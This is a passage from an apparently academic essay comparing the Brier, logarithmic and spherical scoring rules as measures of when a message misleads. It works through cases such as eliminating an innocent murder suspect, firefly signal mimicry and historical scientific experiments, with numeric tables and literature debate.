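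This is because the three scores are steep in different places. The Brier score for a yes/no question is (1 − p)², so a small fall in p raises it by about 2(1 − p) times the size of the fall, which is very little when p is near 1 and most when p is near 0. The logarithmic score responds to the ratio of the old credence to the new one, so a fall from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it as much as a fall from 0.50 to 0.10. The spherical score is steepest when p is about 0.36 and flatter on both sides, so the score of a listener who is already nearly certain of the wrong answer can't get much worse.

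These differences matter when we add up the effects of several messages. Suppose one newspaper article raises a reader's credence in the right answer to a question from 0.60 to 0.90, and another lowers their credence in the right answer to a different question from 0.05 to 0.01. All three rules count the first article as helpful and the second as misleading. But the total misleadingness is −0.072 under the Brier rule, −0.119 under the spherical rule and +1.20 under the logarithmic rule, so only the logarithmic rule implies that the newspaper did more harm than good.

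### Three options

With three options, the rules can disagree about a single message. In each row of this table the first option is true, and a positive number means that the message misled the listener:

| Message | Before | After | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.10, 0.45, 0.45) | (0.15, 0.80, 0.05) | +0.150 | −0.405 | −0.029 |
| B | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | (0.28, 0.36, 0.36) | −0.082 | +0.069 | −0.040 |
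| C | (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.52, 0.35, 0.13) | −0.005 | −0.039 | +0.004 |

Message A is misleading only under the Brier rule, message B only under the logarithmic rule, and message C only under the spherical rule. Reversing a message flips its sign under every rule, so these three messages and their reversals cover all six ways the three rules can disagree. For example, the seeker whom a hostile witness sent south was misled under every rule except the logarithmic one, as happens when message B is reversed.

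The margins for message C are small enough that one could reasonably call it a near tie. The other two messages are harder to dismiss. Message A leaves the listener 80% confident of a falsehood, but it also makes her one and a half times as confident in the truth. Message B slightly lowers her credence in the truth, but it breaks up a false belief she held with credence 0.60.

### What each score depends on

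The logarithmic score depends only on the credence in the true option. Messages A and C raise that credence and message B lowers it, so the logarithmic rule counts only B as misleading.

The spherical score depends on the ratio of each false credence to the true one. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by p gives

spherical score = 1 − 1 / √(1 + (q₁/p)² + (q₂/p)² + …)

The score gets worse when the sum of the squared ratios rises. Before message C, each false option has half the credence of the truth, so the sum is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. After it, the ratios are 0.673 and 0.25, and the sum rises to 0.516 because one squared ratio increases by more than the other decreases. The sum falls from 40.5 to 28.6 with message A and from 4.11 to 3.31 with message B.

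For the Brier score, let C stand for the sum of the squares of all the credences, the true one included. C measures how concentrated the credences are. It equals 1 when the listener is certain of something, true or false, and it is smallest when she spreads her credence evenly. Expanding (1 − p)² in the Brier formula gives

Brier score = 1 − 2p + C

A message therefore helps by raising p and harms by concentrating the credences. Message A raises p from 0.10 to 0.15, which lowers the score by 0.10, but it also raises the concentration term C from 0.415 to 0.665, which adds 0.25. Message B lowers p, which adds 0.04, and lowers the concentration term, which subtracts 0.122. Message C raises p, which subtracts 0.04, and raises the concentration term, which adds only 0.035.

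The spherical score, 1 − p/√C, depends on the same two quantities as the Brier score but trades them off differently. Under the Brier rule, 0.01 more probability on the truth always offsets 0.02 more concentration. Under the spherical rule, the tradeoff is proportional, so if p grows by half, C can grow to 2.25 times its old value before the score worsens. Message A therefore improves the spherical score, because p grew by half and C grew by only 60%. When p is already large, the same absolute gain in p offsets a smaller percentage rise in C. Message C worsens the score because p grew by 4%, enough to offset an 8.2% rise in C, but C rose by 9.3%.

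With two options, p determines C, so the rules always agree. With more options, two listeners can have the same p and different values of C. Douven's *Scoring in Context* describes three colleagues who each give a credence of 0.4 to the candidate who wins a university election. Two of them split the rest 0.1 and 0.5 between the losers, in opposite orders, and the third gives each loser 0.3. All three have a logarithmic score of about 0.92. With the Brier score in the form above, the first two score 0.62 and the third 0.54. (Douven divides by the number of options and so reports 0.21 and 0.18.) The spherical scores also favour the third colleague, at 0.314 against 0.383. For any fixed credence in the truth, the Brier and spherical scores are best when the remaining credence is spread evenly. One of the main disputes between defenders of the Brier and logarithmic rules is whether it should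 matter how the remaining credence is spread.

The Brier and logarithmic rules can disagree about a message that raises credence in the truth, but both count it as helpful if it removes at least 30% of the listener's false credence, however many options there are. Let F be the listener's total credence in false options. The Brier score, where lower is better, is F² plus the sum of the squared false credences. That sum is at most F², so the score lies between F² and 2F². If a message cuts F by 30%, F² falls to 0.49 of its old value, and the new score is at most 0.98 times the old F², even if all the remaining false credence ends up in one option. The old score was at least the old F², so the new score is lower.

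The spherical rule has no such limit. Suppose one of 101 people wrote an anonymous letter, and a reader gives the real author a credence of 0.1 and each of the others 0.009. A message then leads the reader to give the real author 0.5 and one innocent person the other 0.5. The Brier score improves from 0.818 to 0.500 and the logarithmic score from 2.30 to 0.69. The spherical score worsens from 0.257 to 0.293, even though credence in the truth has risen fivefold, because the real author used to have much more credence than any other suspect and now has the same credence as one of them.

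### Monotonicity principles

Fallis and Lewis turned the expectation that evidence makes people more accurate if it favours the truth over every falsehood into formal conditions, called monotonicity principles. They found that all three rules satisfy the simplest of these. Under each rule, a listener becomes more accurate if the truth gains credence and the false options all shrink in the same proportion, as when her credences change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and the first option is true. She also becomes more accurate if credence moves from a false option to the true one, as in the change from (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) to (3/4, 1/4, 0). Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, accepts this second principle but rejects a stronger one that Fallis and Lewis use against the Brier rule.

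In both cases p, the credence in the truth, rises and no false option gains credence, so all three scores must improve. The logarithmic score improves because p is higher. The spherical score improves because no false option's credence rises relative to p and at least one falls. The Brier score improves because (1 − p)² is smaller and none of the other squares is larger.

Many messages raise credence in the truth and in some falsehood together, and then one has to compare the gains. Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, distinguishes two ways to do this, which lead to two versions of a more general principle:

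- In the ratio version, a listener's accuracy doesn't fall if her credence in the truth grows by at least as large a factor as her credence in any false option.
- In the difference version, her accuracy doesn't fall if her credence in the truth rises by at least as many percentage points as her credence in any false option.

Park shows that the logarithmic rule satisfies both versions, the spherical rule only the ratio version, and the Brier rule only the difference version.

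The positive results have short proofs. Under either condition, the credence in the truth cannot fall, because the credences must still sum to 1 and nothing else is allowed to gain more. This settles the matter for the logarithmic rule. For the spherical rule, the ratio condition means that no false credence rises relative to the true one, and those ratios are all that the score depends on. For the Brier rule, let d be the truth's gain and dᵢ the gain of each option, counting losses as negative. The change in the score is

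−2d + sum of dᵢ(oldᵢ + newᵢ)

Under the difference condition, no dᵢ is larger than d. The old and new credences together sum to 2, so the sum on the right is at most 2d, and the score cannot rise.

The spherical rule fails the difference version in cases like the move from (0.60, 0.36, 0.04) to (0.62, 0.38, 0). The truth and its main rival each gain 0.02, but the rival starts lower, so its credence grows by 5.6%, compared with 3.3% for the truth. The spherical score rises from 0.144 to 0.147, while the other two scores fall. The Brier rule fails the ratio version in some cases where a message rules out a false option and leaves the other credences in the same ratios. Fallis and Lewis base their objection to the Brier rule on those cases.

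A message that meets both conditions isn't misleading under any of the three rules. Often one condition is enough because it implies the other. If the listener already thinks the truth is the most likely option, the ratio condition implies the difference condition, because multiplying the largest credence by the largest growth factor gives the largest gain in points. If the listener initially thinks the truth is the least likely option, the difference condition implies the ratio condition, because adding the largest gain in points to the smallest credence gives the largest growth factor. So the Brier rule can count a message that meets the ratio condition as misleading only if the listener initially thought some falsehood more likely than the truth. The spherical rule can count a message that meets the difference condition as misleading only if the truth wasn't initially the least likely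 option.

Neither condition is necessary for the rules to agree. Park considers a move from (3/12, 3/12, 3/12, 3/12) to (4/12, 2/12, 5/12, 0), with the first option true. The false third option gains more than the truth by either measure, and Park thinks it is unclear whether the person is better off. All three scores improve, from 0.750 to 0.646 under the Brier rule, from 1.39 to 1.10 under the logarithmic rule and from 0.500 to 0.404 under the spherical rule. Park also finds that Fallis and Lewis confuse the difference version of the principle with its converse. They meant their example to show that the Brier rule fails the difference version, but it refutes only the converse, because the Brier score improves even though a false option gains more points than the truth.

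### Ranking imperfect forecasts

When the benchmark is an informed credence, the three rules can disagree about a yes/no question too. They agree on which outcomes the message helps in but disagree on how much it helps or hurts, and this can change the sign of the expected misleadingness.

Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.7 in rain, and compare a listener at 0.5 with one at 0.9. The divergences from the informed credence are:

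| Listener's credence in rain | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 |

Suppose the chance of rain is 70% and a message moves a listener's probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9. The message is misleading under the logarithmic rule, helpful under the spherical rule, and makes no difference to her expected score under the Brier rule. Under the logarithmic rule, it improves her score by 0.59 if it rains and worsens it by 1.61 if it doesn't, so with a 30% chance of a dry day, the expected loss outweighs the expected gain.

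*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that this pattern is general. When two forecasts for a yes/no question miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, and neither forecast is 0 or 1, their expected Brier scores are equal. The more uncertain forecast has the better expected logarithmic score, and the less uncertain one has the better expected spherical score. The only exception is a true probability of one half, where the forecasts tie under all three rules.

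Machete also shows that the logarithmic rule can rank a forecast higher even though it is further from the true probability. In the rain example, a credence of 0.88 is off by 0.18 and a credence of 0.5 is off by 0.20, so 0.88 has the better Brier divergence. But its logarithmic divergence is 0.115, worse than the 0.082 for 0.5. The two rules disagree in this way whenever a credence between about 0.858 and 0.9 is compared with 0.5.

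This work starts from Savage's 1971 remark that any grounds for choosing among scoring rules must come from the ways real people fall short of the ideal. Machete reports that Bickel compared the Brier, logarithmic and spherical rules on real forecasts in 2007 and found that they produced different rankings. But in 2011 Boero and colleagues found that the logarithmic rule and two quadratic rules ranked two sets of UK inflation forecasts similarly.

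Strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same two forecasts differently. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example with a continuous quantity that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two forecasts have the right centre, but one has too large a standard deviation, such as 2, and the other has too small a one, such as 1/2. The wide, more cautious forecast has the better expected score under the logarithmic rule and the quadratic rule, which is the continuous counterpart of the Brier rule. The two forecasts tie under the spherical rule. The narrow forecast is better under the continuous ranked probability score, another strictly proper rule, which compares cumulative probabilities. Du warns that the example shows only that rankings can differ, and that none of these rules favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.

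The rules can disagree much more about rare events. In *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) took a published five-year forecast for Italy covering 8,993 map cells and treated its probabilities of an earthquake of magnitude 4.95 or above as the true ones. They then scored copies of the forecast in which every probability was multiplied or divided by the same factor. Dividing by 1,000 gave a better expected Brier score than multiplying by 4, but the logarithmic rule ranked these two copies in the opposite order.

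The arithmetic for one cell shows why. Suppose the true probability is 0.001. Dividing it by 1,000 gives a forecast of 0.000001, which is off by about 0.001, while multiplying it by 4 gives 0.004, which is off by 0.003. The Brier divergence depends on these absolute errors, so the lower forecast scores better. The logarithmic divergence depends mainly on relative errors here, and it is 0.0059 for the lower forecast and 0.0016 for the higher one. The spherical ranking agrees with the Brier ranking. A message that moved a resident from 0.004 to 0.000001 would therefore be helpful under the Brier and spherical rules but misleading under the logarithmic rule, because the new forecast is too low by a factor of 1,000.

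The choice of rule also affects how easily an analyst can tell from outcomes which forecast is better. Serafini and colleagues compare a forecast of 0.001 with one a third as large, for 10,000 cells that each have the same probability of an earthquake. They choose a forecast only if a confidence interval for the average difference in scores excludes zero. If 0.001 is correct, an analyst has a 30% chance of choosing it with the logarithmic rule and a 21% chance with the Brier rule. In nearly all other cases, the record is too short to choose either forecast. If the lower forecast is correct, the chance of choosing it is about 15% with either rule.

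## A true statement that rules out a false possibility

Tom has committed a murder. A listener who doesn't know this has a credence of 1/7 that Tom is guilty and 3/7 for each of two innocent men, Dick and Harry. A witness then shows that Harry was abroad at the time, which doesn't help the listener decide between Tom and Dick. The listener's credence in Harry's guilt drops to zero, and the other two stay in the ratio of 1 to 3, rising to 1/4 for Tom and 3/4 for Dick. Lewis and Fallis, who devised the case, find it obvious that the listener's beliefs have become more accurate. Under the Brier rule they have become less accurate, so a true and relevant statement counts as misleading.

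| Rule | Before | After | Misleadingness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 1.102 | 1.125 | +0.023 |
| Logarithmic | 1.946 | 1.386 | −0.560 |
| Spherical | 0.771 | 0.684 | −0.087 |

The rise in Tom's credence lowers the Brier score by 0.214, but most of Harry's credence goes to Dick, and this extra concentration adds 0.237. The logarithmic score improves because Tom's credence has gone up. The spherical score improves because Dick's credence stays at three times Tom's while Harry's falls from three times Tom's to zero. Neither the logarithmic nor the spherical rule can count an elimination as misleading if the listener initially gives the truth some credence.

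### How unlikely the truth has to be

Suppose the truth has credence p and two false options have (1 − p)/2 each. The Brier score is then

(1 − p)² + 2((1 − p)/2)² = 1.5(1 − p)²

Ruling out one false option leaves a total credence of (1 + p)/2. Dividing the remaining credences by this total gives 2p/(1 + p) for the truth and (1 − p)/(1 + p) for the surviving falsehood, so the new score is

2(1 − p)² / (1 + p)²

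The new score is higher when (1 + p)² is less than 4/3, that is, when p is below 2/√3 − 1, or about 0.155. Tom's p is 1/7, or about 0.143, which is just under the threshold, so the rise is small. As p approaches zero, the rise approaches 0.5.

The threshold changes if the false options have unequal credences. If the listener has credence q in the falsehood that survives and e in the one that the message rules out, the Brier score goes from 2(q² + qe + e²) to 2q²/(1 − e)². When e is very small, the score rises only if q is above about one half. The message can therefore count as misleading under the Brier rule even if the listener starts with almost half of their credence in the truth.

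Lewis and colleagues try to illustrate this with research on autism around 1999. Their scientist assigns credence 0.45 to the true view (environmental causes exist, but the MMR vaccine isn't one of them), 0.50 to the view that there are no environmental causes, and 0.05 to the view that the vaccine is a cause. New studies then rule out the vaccine. Lewis and colleagues report that the Brier score rises from 0.555 to 0.562, but only because they round the final credences to 0.47 and 0.53. Without rounding, it falls slightly, to 0.554. Their point still holds for other starting credences, such as (0.40, 0.55, 0.05), where ruling out the vaccine raises the score from 0.665 to 0.670.

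Lewis and Fallis also extend the murder case to any number of innocent suspects, each with three times the culprit's credence. When n of them remain, the Brier score is 9n(n + 1)/(3n + 1)², which rises as n falls, all the way down to n = 1:

| Innocent suspects left | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.030 | 3.434 | 0.895 |
| 5 | 1.055 | 2.773 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 1.102 | 1.946 | 0.771 |
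| 1 | 1.125 | 1.386 | 0.684 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a detective clears ten innocent people one at a time, nine of her ten statements are misleading under the Brier rule. The tenth improves the listener's score enough to make the whole series helpful, but stopping after the ninth would have done harm. The culprit doesn't have to be as unlikely as in this example. With ten innocent suspects left, clearing one of them worsens the score if each has more than about 2.1 times the culprit's credence. With two left, the threshold is about 2.7 times.

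If the listener starts with equal credences, every elimination improves the Brier score, so one could object that the listener should have started that way. Lewis and Fallis answer that a little unlucky early evidence could still push the listener's credence in the truth well below the credences in its rivals, after which the listener could make no progress by elimination until the last step.

### The firefly's signal

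Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that answer it. Skyrms considered this a clear case of deception. Fallis and Lewis disagree, at least for a population at equilibrium, where a male's response reflects how often each kind of female sends the signal. The male faces three possibilities: a predator is nearby, a mate is nearby, or neither is. The signal rules out the last possibility and leaves the odds between predator and mate unchanged. When the mimicry first evolved, the signal misled males by making a mate seem much more likely relative to a predator. At equilibrium, on Fallis and Lewis's view, it no longer misleads them and therefore doesn't deceive them. They admit that this conclusion is hard to accept, but they accept it.

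In support, they say that eliminating a false option in such a case is an improvement on every measure of inaccuracy in the literature. That is true for the equal starting credences they assume for simplicity. But suppose predators are rarer than mates, and the male starts with credences of 0.05 in a predator, 0.45 in a mate and 0.50 in nobody. A predator signals, and his credences change to 0.10, 0.90 and 0. His Brier score worsens from 1.355 to 1.620, while his logarithmic score improves from 2.996 to 2.303 and his spherical score from 0.926 to 0.890. Under the Brier rule, the signal therefore misleads him, and since the predator gains from it, it counts as deceptive, as Skyrms thought.

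This verdict depends on how common predators are. If the male's credence that nobody is there starts at 0.50, the Brier rule counts a predator's signal as misleading only if predators send less than about 23% of the signals. In this example, where one sender in ten is a predator, the signal still makes males more accurate on average, improving their Brier score across all senders from 0.635 to 0.180.

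Skyrms described a game in which every signal is deceptive by his test, and believed that it refuted Kant's view that universal deception is impossible. Fallis and Lewis reply that the signals in this game only eliminate false options, so none of them misleads. A more general reply applies to any listener who updates correctly. His new credences match how often each state occurs when speakers send the signal, so an informative signal improves his expected score under any strictly proper rule. It must therefore make him more accurate in at least one of the states in which speakers send it.

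### Neutral evidence and bad starting points

Lewis and Fallis generalize their judgement about Tom's case into a requirement called Elimination. If a message removes all credence from a false option and leaves the other credences in the same ratios, the listener must become more accurate. Because the Brier rule violates this requirement, they conclude that it doesn't measure accuracy.

Defenders of the Brier rule can point out that good evidence sometimes misleads through bad luck. Five heads in a row from a fair coin will make a reasonable person suspect that the coin is biased, which is a loss on any sensible measure. Lewis and Fallis answer that Tom's case involves no such bad luck. They assume that the evidence of Harry's innocence could not have turned up if Harry were guilty, and that it was equally likely to turn up whether Tom or Dick was guilty. They ask their opponents to explain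 how such evidence could mislead anyone.

One explanation is that neutral evidence can increase the effect of a mistake the listener has already made. This listener thought Dick three times as likely as Tom. Before the message, that mistake affected only the 4/7 of the listener's credence that the two men shared, and afterwards it affects all of it. Lewis and Fallis consider a similar suggestion from the philosopher James Joyce, that the starting credences "aim" the change in belief. They reject it because they see no independent reason to think that a bad starting point should prevent progress. But on the definition used here, a message is misleading because of its effect on a particular listener's beliefs, and that effect can depend on the listener's starting credences.

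Another defence is that, under any strictly proper rule, a person who updates correctly on new evidence expects to become more accurate, and nobody who is ignorant of the truth can hope for more. Lewis and Fallis accept this, but they point out that an onlooker who knows that Tom did it can still ask whether the listener is now closer to the truth. This is the question that a measure of misleadingness has to answer, and Dunn, who defends the Brier verdict, agrees that it is a fair one.

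The best support for Elimination comes from the history of science. In 1887 Michelson and Morley ruled out the theory that the Earth moves through a stationary ether, a substance thought to carry light. This left the false theory that the Earth drags the ether along with it, and the true theory, then considered unlikely, that there is no ether. Lewis and colleagues give a physicist of the time starting credences of 0.04 in no ether and 0.48 in each of the ether theories. The experiment raises her Brier score from 1.38 to 1.70. The credences are invented, but the score would also rise with a wide range of others. Yet it is hard to believe that the experiment misled physicists.

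Lewis and colleagues contrast the ether experiment, which one might call a wrong turn on the way to the truth, with a real wrong turn. In 1748 Needham and Buffon boiled gravy in sealed containers, later saw things moving in it, and took this as support for spontaneous generation. The ether experiment ruled out a falsehood and gave the truth extra credence, but Needham and Buffon's observation did neither.

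### Falsehoods that are close to the truth

Dunn argues that Elimination is false because some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others, and ruling out a close one can do harm. In his main example, with some details invented here, the culprit is a man with red hair and a limp. The listener assigns credence 0.80 to a woman with red hair and a limp, 0.19 to a man with neither trait, and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the three other descriptions of a man, including the true one. After learning that the culprit is a man, the listener is 95% confident that he has neither trait. Credence in "man" has risen from 0.20 to 1, but credence in red hair and in a limp has fallen from 0.81 to 0.03 each.

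The Brier score over the full descriptions rises from 1.67 to 1.87, as Dunn thinks it should. But it would rise by the same amount if the culprit were a man with a limp whose hair was not red, even though the message would then leave the listener almost entirely right about two of the three traits. Dunn therefore proposes to score each trait as a separate yes/no question and add the scores. By this measure, the message misleads in the first version, where the Brier total rises from 0.71 to 1.87, and helps in the second, where it falls from 1.33 to 0.94. Adding logarithmic scores for each trait gives the same results.

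More generally, Dunn's scores are weighted sums over propositions, with large weights on the propositions that matter most. Equal weights wouldn't capture closeness to the truth. *Accuracy and Verisimilitude* (Schoenfield 2022) explains that if we count every proposition formed from the possible answers, someone certain that our solar system has seven planets is right about exactly as many propositions as someone certain that it has one. The first person seems closer to the truth only because we care more about propositions like "there are at least six planets" than about ones like "there are either one or eight planets".

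Because of the weights, whether a message is misleading depends on the question. In another of Dunn's examples, tomorrow will be both rainy and windy. A forecaster gives this a credence of 0.1 and gives 0.3 each to rain alone, wind alone and neither. She then learns that there will be rain or wind. Her credences in rain and in wind both rise from 0.40 to 0.57, so she is more accurate about each. But if she mainly wants to know whether rain and wind will go together, meaning both or neither, the same information misled her, because her credence that they will has fallen from 0.40 to 0.14.

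Oddie, in *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, also thinks that Fallis and Lewis's principle gives bad results once some falsehoods are closer to the truth than others, but he doubts that any strictly proper rule can properly account for closeness. He proposes that nobody should become less accurate by moving all of her credence in a set of falsehoods onto the one closest to the truth. Suppose tomorrow will be hot and rainy. Ann is certain that it will be hot and dry, while Beth splits her credence evenly between hot and dry, and cool and rainy. Both possibilities get one thing wrong, so on Oddie's principle Ann must be at least as accurate as Beth. But scoring heat and rain separately by the Brier rule gives Ann a penalty of 0 + 1 = 1 and Beth a penalty of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so Beth is more accurate.

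Other strictly proper rules give the same ranking as long as they treat "yes" and "no" alike. Someone with a credence of 1/2 must expect a worse score from becoming certain, so two credences of 1/2 must receive a smaller total penalty than one perfect answer and one certain mistake. Oddie proves that the conflict arises for a wide class of rules, whatever weights one gives to the propositions.

Dunn and Schoenfield both respond that Oddie's principle is too strong, since one can value closeness to the truth and still think that Ann has committed herself too firmly to a falsehood. Schoenfield proves that if two people give the truth the same credence and spread their credences equally evenly over the relevant falsehoods, a weighted Brier score favours the person whose credences are closer to the truth. She worked with particular kinds of possibilities, such as numbers of planets. McCutcheon's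 *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* (2020) then proved that every set of possibilities has a proper measure that values closeness in Schoenfield's sense. Schoenfield also shows that using plain distance from the truth, without squaring, would remove the need to hold evenness fixed, but that rule isn't proper and it rewards overconfidence.

Lewis and Fallis don't deny that closeness matters, but they reply that it makes no difference in the murder case, because Dick is no closer to being Tom than Harry is. Lewis and colleagues also test weighted scores on two historical examples. In one, from the 1840s, Semmelweis showed that hand-washing prevented childbed fever, which ruled out "bad air" and moved belief towards particles from corpses. The real cause was microbes carried on hands. The ordinary Brier rule counts his evidence as misleading, but scoring "carried on hands" and "caused by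 microbes" separately reverses that result, because credence in the first rises from 0.19 to 1 while credence in the second stays at 0.01.

Their other example is Foucault's experiment of 1850, which ruled out Newton's particle theory of light and left the wave theory dominant. In fact, light comes in discrete units and also behaves like a wave. The weighted Brier score still worsens here, and Lewis and colleagues conclude that weighting doesn't fix the Brier rule. But the scientist's credence that light comes in discrete units falls from 0.22 to 0.025, so it is reasonable to say that the experiment misled on that question. The total logarithmic score for the two features also worsens, from 1.76 to 3.71.

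### Concentrating belief on one falsehood

Dunn's second reply applies even when no falsehood is closer to the truth than another. Accurate credences are high in truths and low in falsehoods. If two people give the truth no credence, but one is certain of a particular falsehood and the other spreads her credence over many, they are equally inaccurate about the truth. The second is more accurate about the falsehoods because she gives each of them very little credence. Dunn compares her to someone who withholds judgement instead of believing something false. He concludes that the listener in the murder case really is worse off at (1/4, 3/4, 0), because too much credence has gone to Dick.

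Lewis and Fallis accept for the sake of argument that concentration can be a loss, but they think the Brier rule gives it too much weight. Suppose the culprit has neither red hair nor a limp, and the listener gives 1/2 to red hair alone and 1/6 each to a limp alone, to both traits and to neither. Learning that the culprit has no limp moves the listener to 3/4 on red hair alone and 1/4 on neither. The message rules out two false descriptions, including the one furthest from the truth, and raises credence in the truth from 1/6 to 1/4. Yet the Brier score worsens from 1 to 1.125, or from 0.556 to 0.563 if we score the two traits separately. The sum of the logarithmic scores for the traits instead improves, from 1.50 to 1.39.

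Lewis and colleagues also offer a case with almost no concentration. The truth has a credence of 0.095, nine falsehoods have 0.1 each, and a tenth has 0.005. Ruling out the tenth leaves no option with a credence much above 0.1, yet the Brier score still rises, though only by 0.00002. Few people will have a firm intuition about a change that small.

Lewis and Fallis hold that a listener gains accuracy when a message rules out a false option, and loses accuracy when the truth keeps the same credence and the remaining credence becomes more concentrated. These two kinds of change are identical when the truth has zero credence, so a move from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0) must be neutral. The spherical score is 1 before and after this move, while the Brier score rises from 1.5 to 2. Lewis and Fallis amend Elimination to allow for this exception.

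This argument won't persuade Dunn, because it assumes that elimination is always a gain, which he denies. Its conclusion is also hard to accept, because it implies that someone who has wrongly excluded Tom is no less accurate when certain of Dick's guilt than when undecided between Dick and Harry. Lewis and Fallis concede that this consequence is less intuitive but see no way around it.

The Brier rule is an unreliable guide to when a speaker misleads with a true statement. Suppose a speaker knows that Tom did it and mentions only Harry's alibi so that Dick will take the blame. Many people would say that she misled the listener, which may make the Brier verdict look more attractive. But if the listener starts at (1/5, 2/5, 2/5), the same trick leads to (1/3, 2/3, 0), and the Brier score improves from 0.96 to 0.89. Sobel's definition counts the speaker as deceptive in both cases without any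 scoring rule, because she could have named Tom.

### Ratios, differences and irrelevant details

Lewis and Fallis defend Elimination but acknowledge that it can seem wrong in extreme cases. It implies that a listener makes progress by moving from (0.001, 0.4995, 0.4995) to (0.002, 0.998, 0), although the surviving falsehood has gained nearly 0.5 and the truth only 0.001. They respond that credence measures relative confidence, so we should compare ratios, and both credences have almost exactly doubled. Anyone who compares differences instead will find the Brier rule's verdict natural, since the rule satisfies the difference version of monotonicity.

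Park argues that the case for ratios rests on a doubtful idea, the law of likelihood, which holds that evidence supports two hypotheses equally if they make it equally probable. Suppose we draw a card from a shuffled deck and learn that it isn't black. This evidence is certain if the card is a heart. It is also certain if the card is a heart and my lottery ticket will win, so by the law of likelihood it supports both hypotheses equally. Park finds this counterintuitive because the second hypothesis requires much more to be true.

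Park builds an elimination case from this example. The lottery goes ahead only if the card is a heart, and the card is a heart and the ticket wins. The listener considers four possibilities, which are a heart with a winning ticket, a heart with a losing ticket, a diamond, and a black card. If the ticket has a 1 in 100 chance of winning, learning that the card isn't black worsens the listener's Brier score from 1.369 to 1.485. If the ticket has an even chance, the same news improves the score from 1.094 to 0.875. Park counts this sensitivity to the ticket's chances in the Brier rule's favour, because he thinks very specific truths should be harder to support.

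The example can also count against the Brier rule. If the options are only heart, diamond and black, the news changes the listener's probabilities from (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), and her Brier score improves from 0.875 to 0.500. So the same news helps a listener who is thinking only about suits but misleads her if her options also include what happens to a long-shot ticket. Under the logarithmic rule, her score improves by ln 2 in both cases.

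Park also suggests a weaker version of Elimination, which applies only when the surviving options all have equal credences. Every strictly proper rule that treats the options alike satisfies it. Because the surviving options have equal credences before and after the message, the listener's score changes by the same amount whichever of them is true. The expected score must improve, so the score must improve in every case. The Brier rule satisfies this weaker version only because it doesn't apply to the murder case, where Dick starts with three times Tom's credence.

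### Scoring each suspect separately

The logarithmic and spherical rules pass Lewis and Fallis's test only when they give one score to the whole list of options. An analyst could instead ask the listener about Tom, Dick and Harry separately, score each answer, and add up the scores. The logarithmic total is then −ln p for the true option plus −ln(1 − q) for each false one, where p and q are the listener's credences in those options, so each false option adds a penalty that grows with the listener's credence in it.

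With this change, the logarithmic rule also counts some eliminations as misleading. Suppose Tom is guilty and the listener moves from (1/13, 6/13, 6/13) to (1/7, 6/7, 0). The total rises from 3.80 to 3.89. Including the negations, such as "Tom didn't do it", doubles both figures to 7.61 and 7.78 and leaves the verdict unchanged. The spherical rule, summed in the same way, fails on the original murder case, where the total rises from 1.24 to 1.37. With two equally likely false options, these are the credences in the truth below which each rule counts the elimination of one of them as misleading:

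| Rule | One score for the whole list | Summed over options |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Logarithmic | never | 0.087 |
| Spherical | never | 0.206 |

Lewis and Fallis show that the problem affects every strictly proper rule that adds up scores for separate propositions, varies smoothly with credence and treats "yes" and "no" alike. The reason is the one that made Beth more accurate than Ann. Two credences of 1/2 in falsehoods receive a smaller total penalty than one certain mistake and one perfect answer, so the total worsens when the listener moves from (0, 1/2, 1/2) to (0, 1, 0). If the penalties are finite, the result is almost the same for a listener who gives Tom a tiny credence, and that listener makes the move by eliminating the third possibility. Logarithmic penalties have no upper limit, but the total still worsens because the penalty for near-certainty about Dick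 grows without bound as the credence in Tom shrinks.

One solution, which Lewis and colleagues mention, is to score only the true propositions and ignore credence in falsehoods. This satisfies Elimination, but it is safe only if the listener's credences are guaranteed to sum to 1. As Park points out, a listener who is certain of each of three incompatible options would have a perfect score. A speaker who persuaded someone that Tom, Dick and Harry had each committed the murder alone would therefore count as having fully informed them.

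## Near-zero credences and unbounded penalties

The Brier and spherical rules both limit the penalty a listener can receive. For a yes/no question, the maximum under either rule is 1, for being certain of the wrong answer. The logarithmic penalty has no maximum, because it rises by ln 2 (about 0.693) each time the credence in the truth halves, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.000002 to 0.000001, and a positive credence can be halved indefinitely. At a credence of zero, the penalty is infinite.

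Here is the misleadingness of three messages about a yes/no question:

| Credence in the right answer | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.001 to 0.000001 | 0.002 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 0.50 to one in a trillion | 0.75 | 26.94 | 0.71 |

Suppose one message lowers a listener's credence in the truth from 0.9 to 0.5, and another lowers it from 0.001 to 0.000001. Under the logarithmic rule, the second fall is almost twelve times as bad as the first. Under the Brier rule, it is only about 1/120 as bad, because a listener with a credence of 0.001 in the truth already has a penalty of 0.998 out of a maximum of 1.

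Different rules use different units, so *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel 2007) puts them on a common scale. On this scale, certainty of the truth gets the same score under every rule, and so does an even spread of credence. Suppose the second score is one point lower than the first. On a yes/no question, moving from an even split to certainty of the wrong answer then lowers the score by a further 3 points under the Brier rule, 2.41 under the spherical rule, and infinitely many under the logarithmic rule.

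### One message against many

A drop in credence in the truth from 0.50 to one in a trillion increases the penalty about 46 times as much as a drop from 0.90 to 0.50 under the logarithmic rule, but only about three times as much under the Brier rule.

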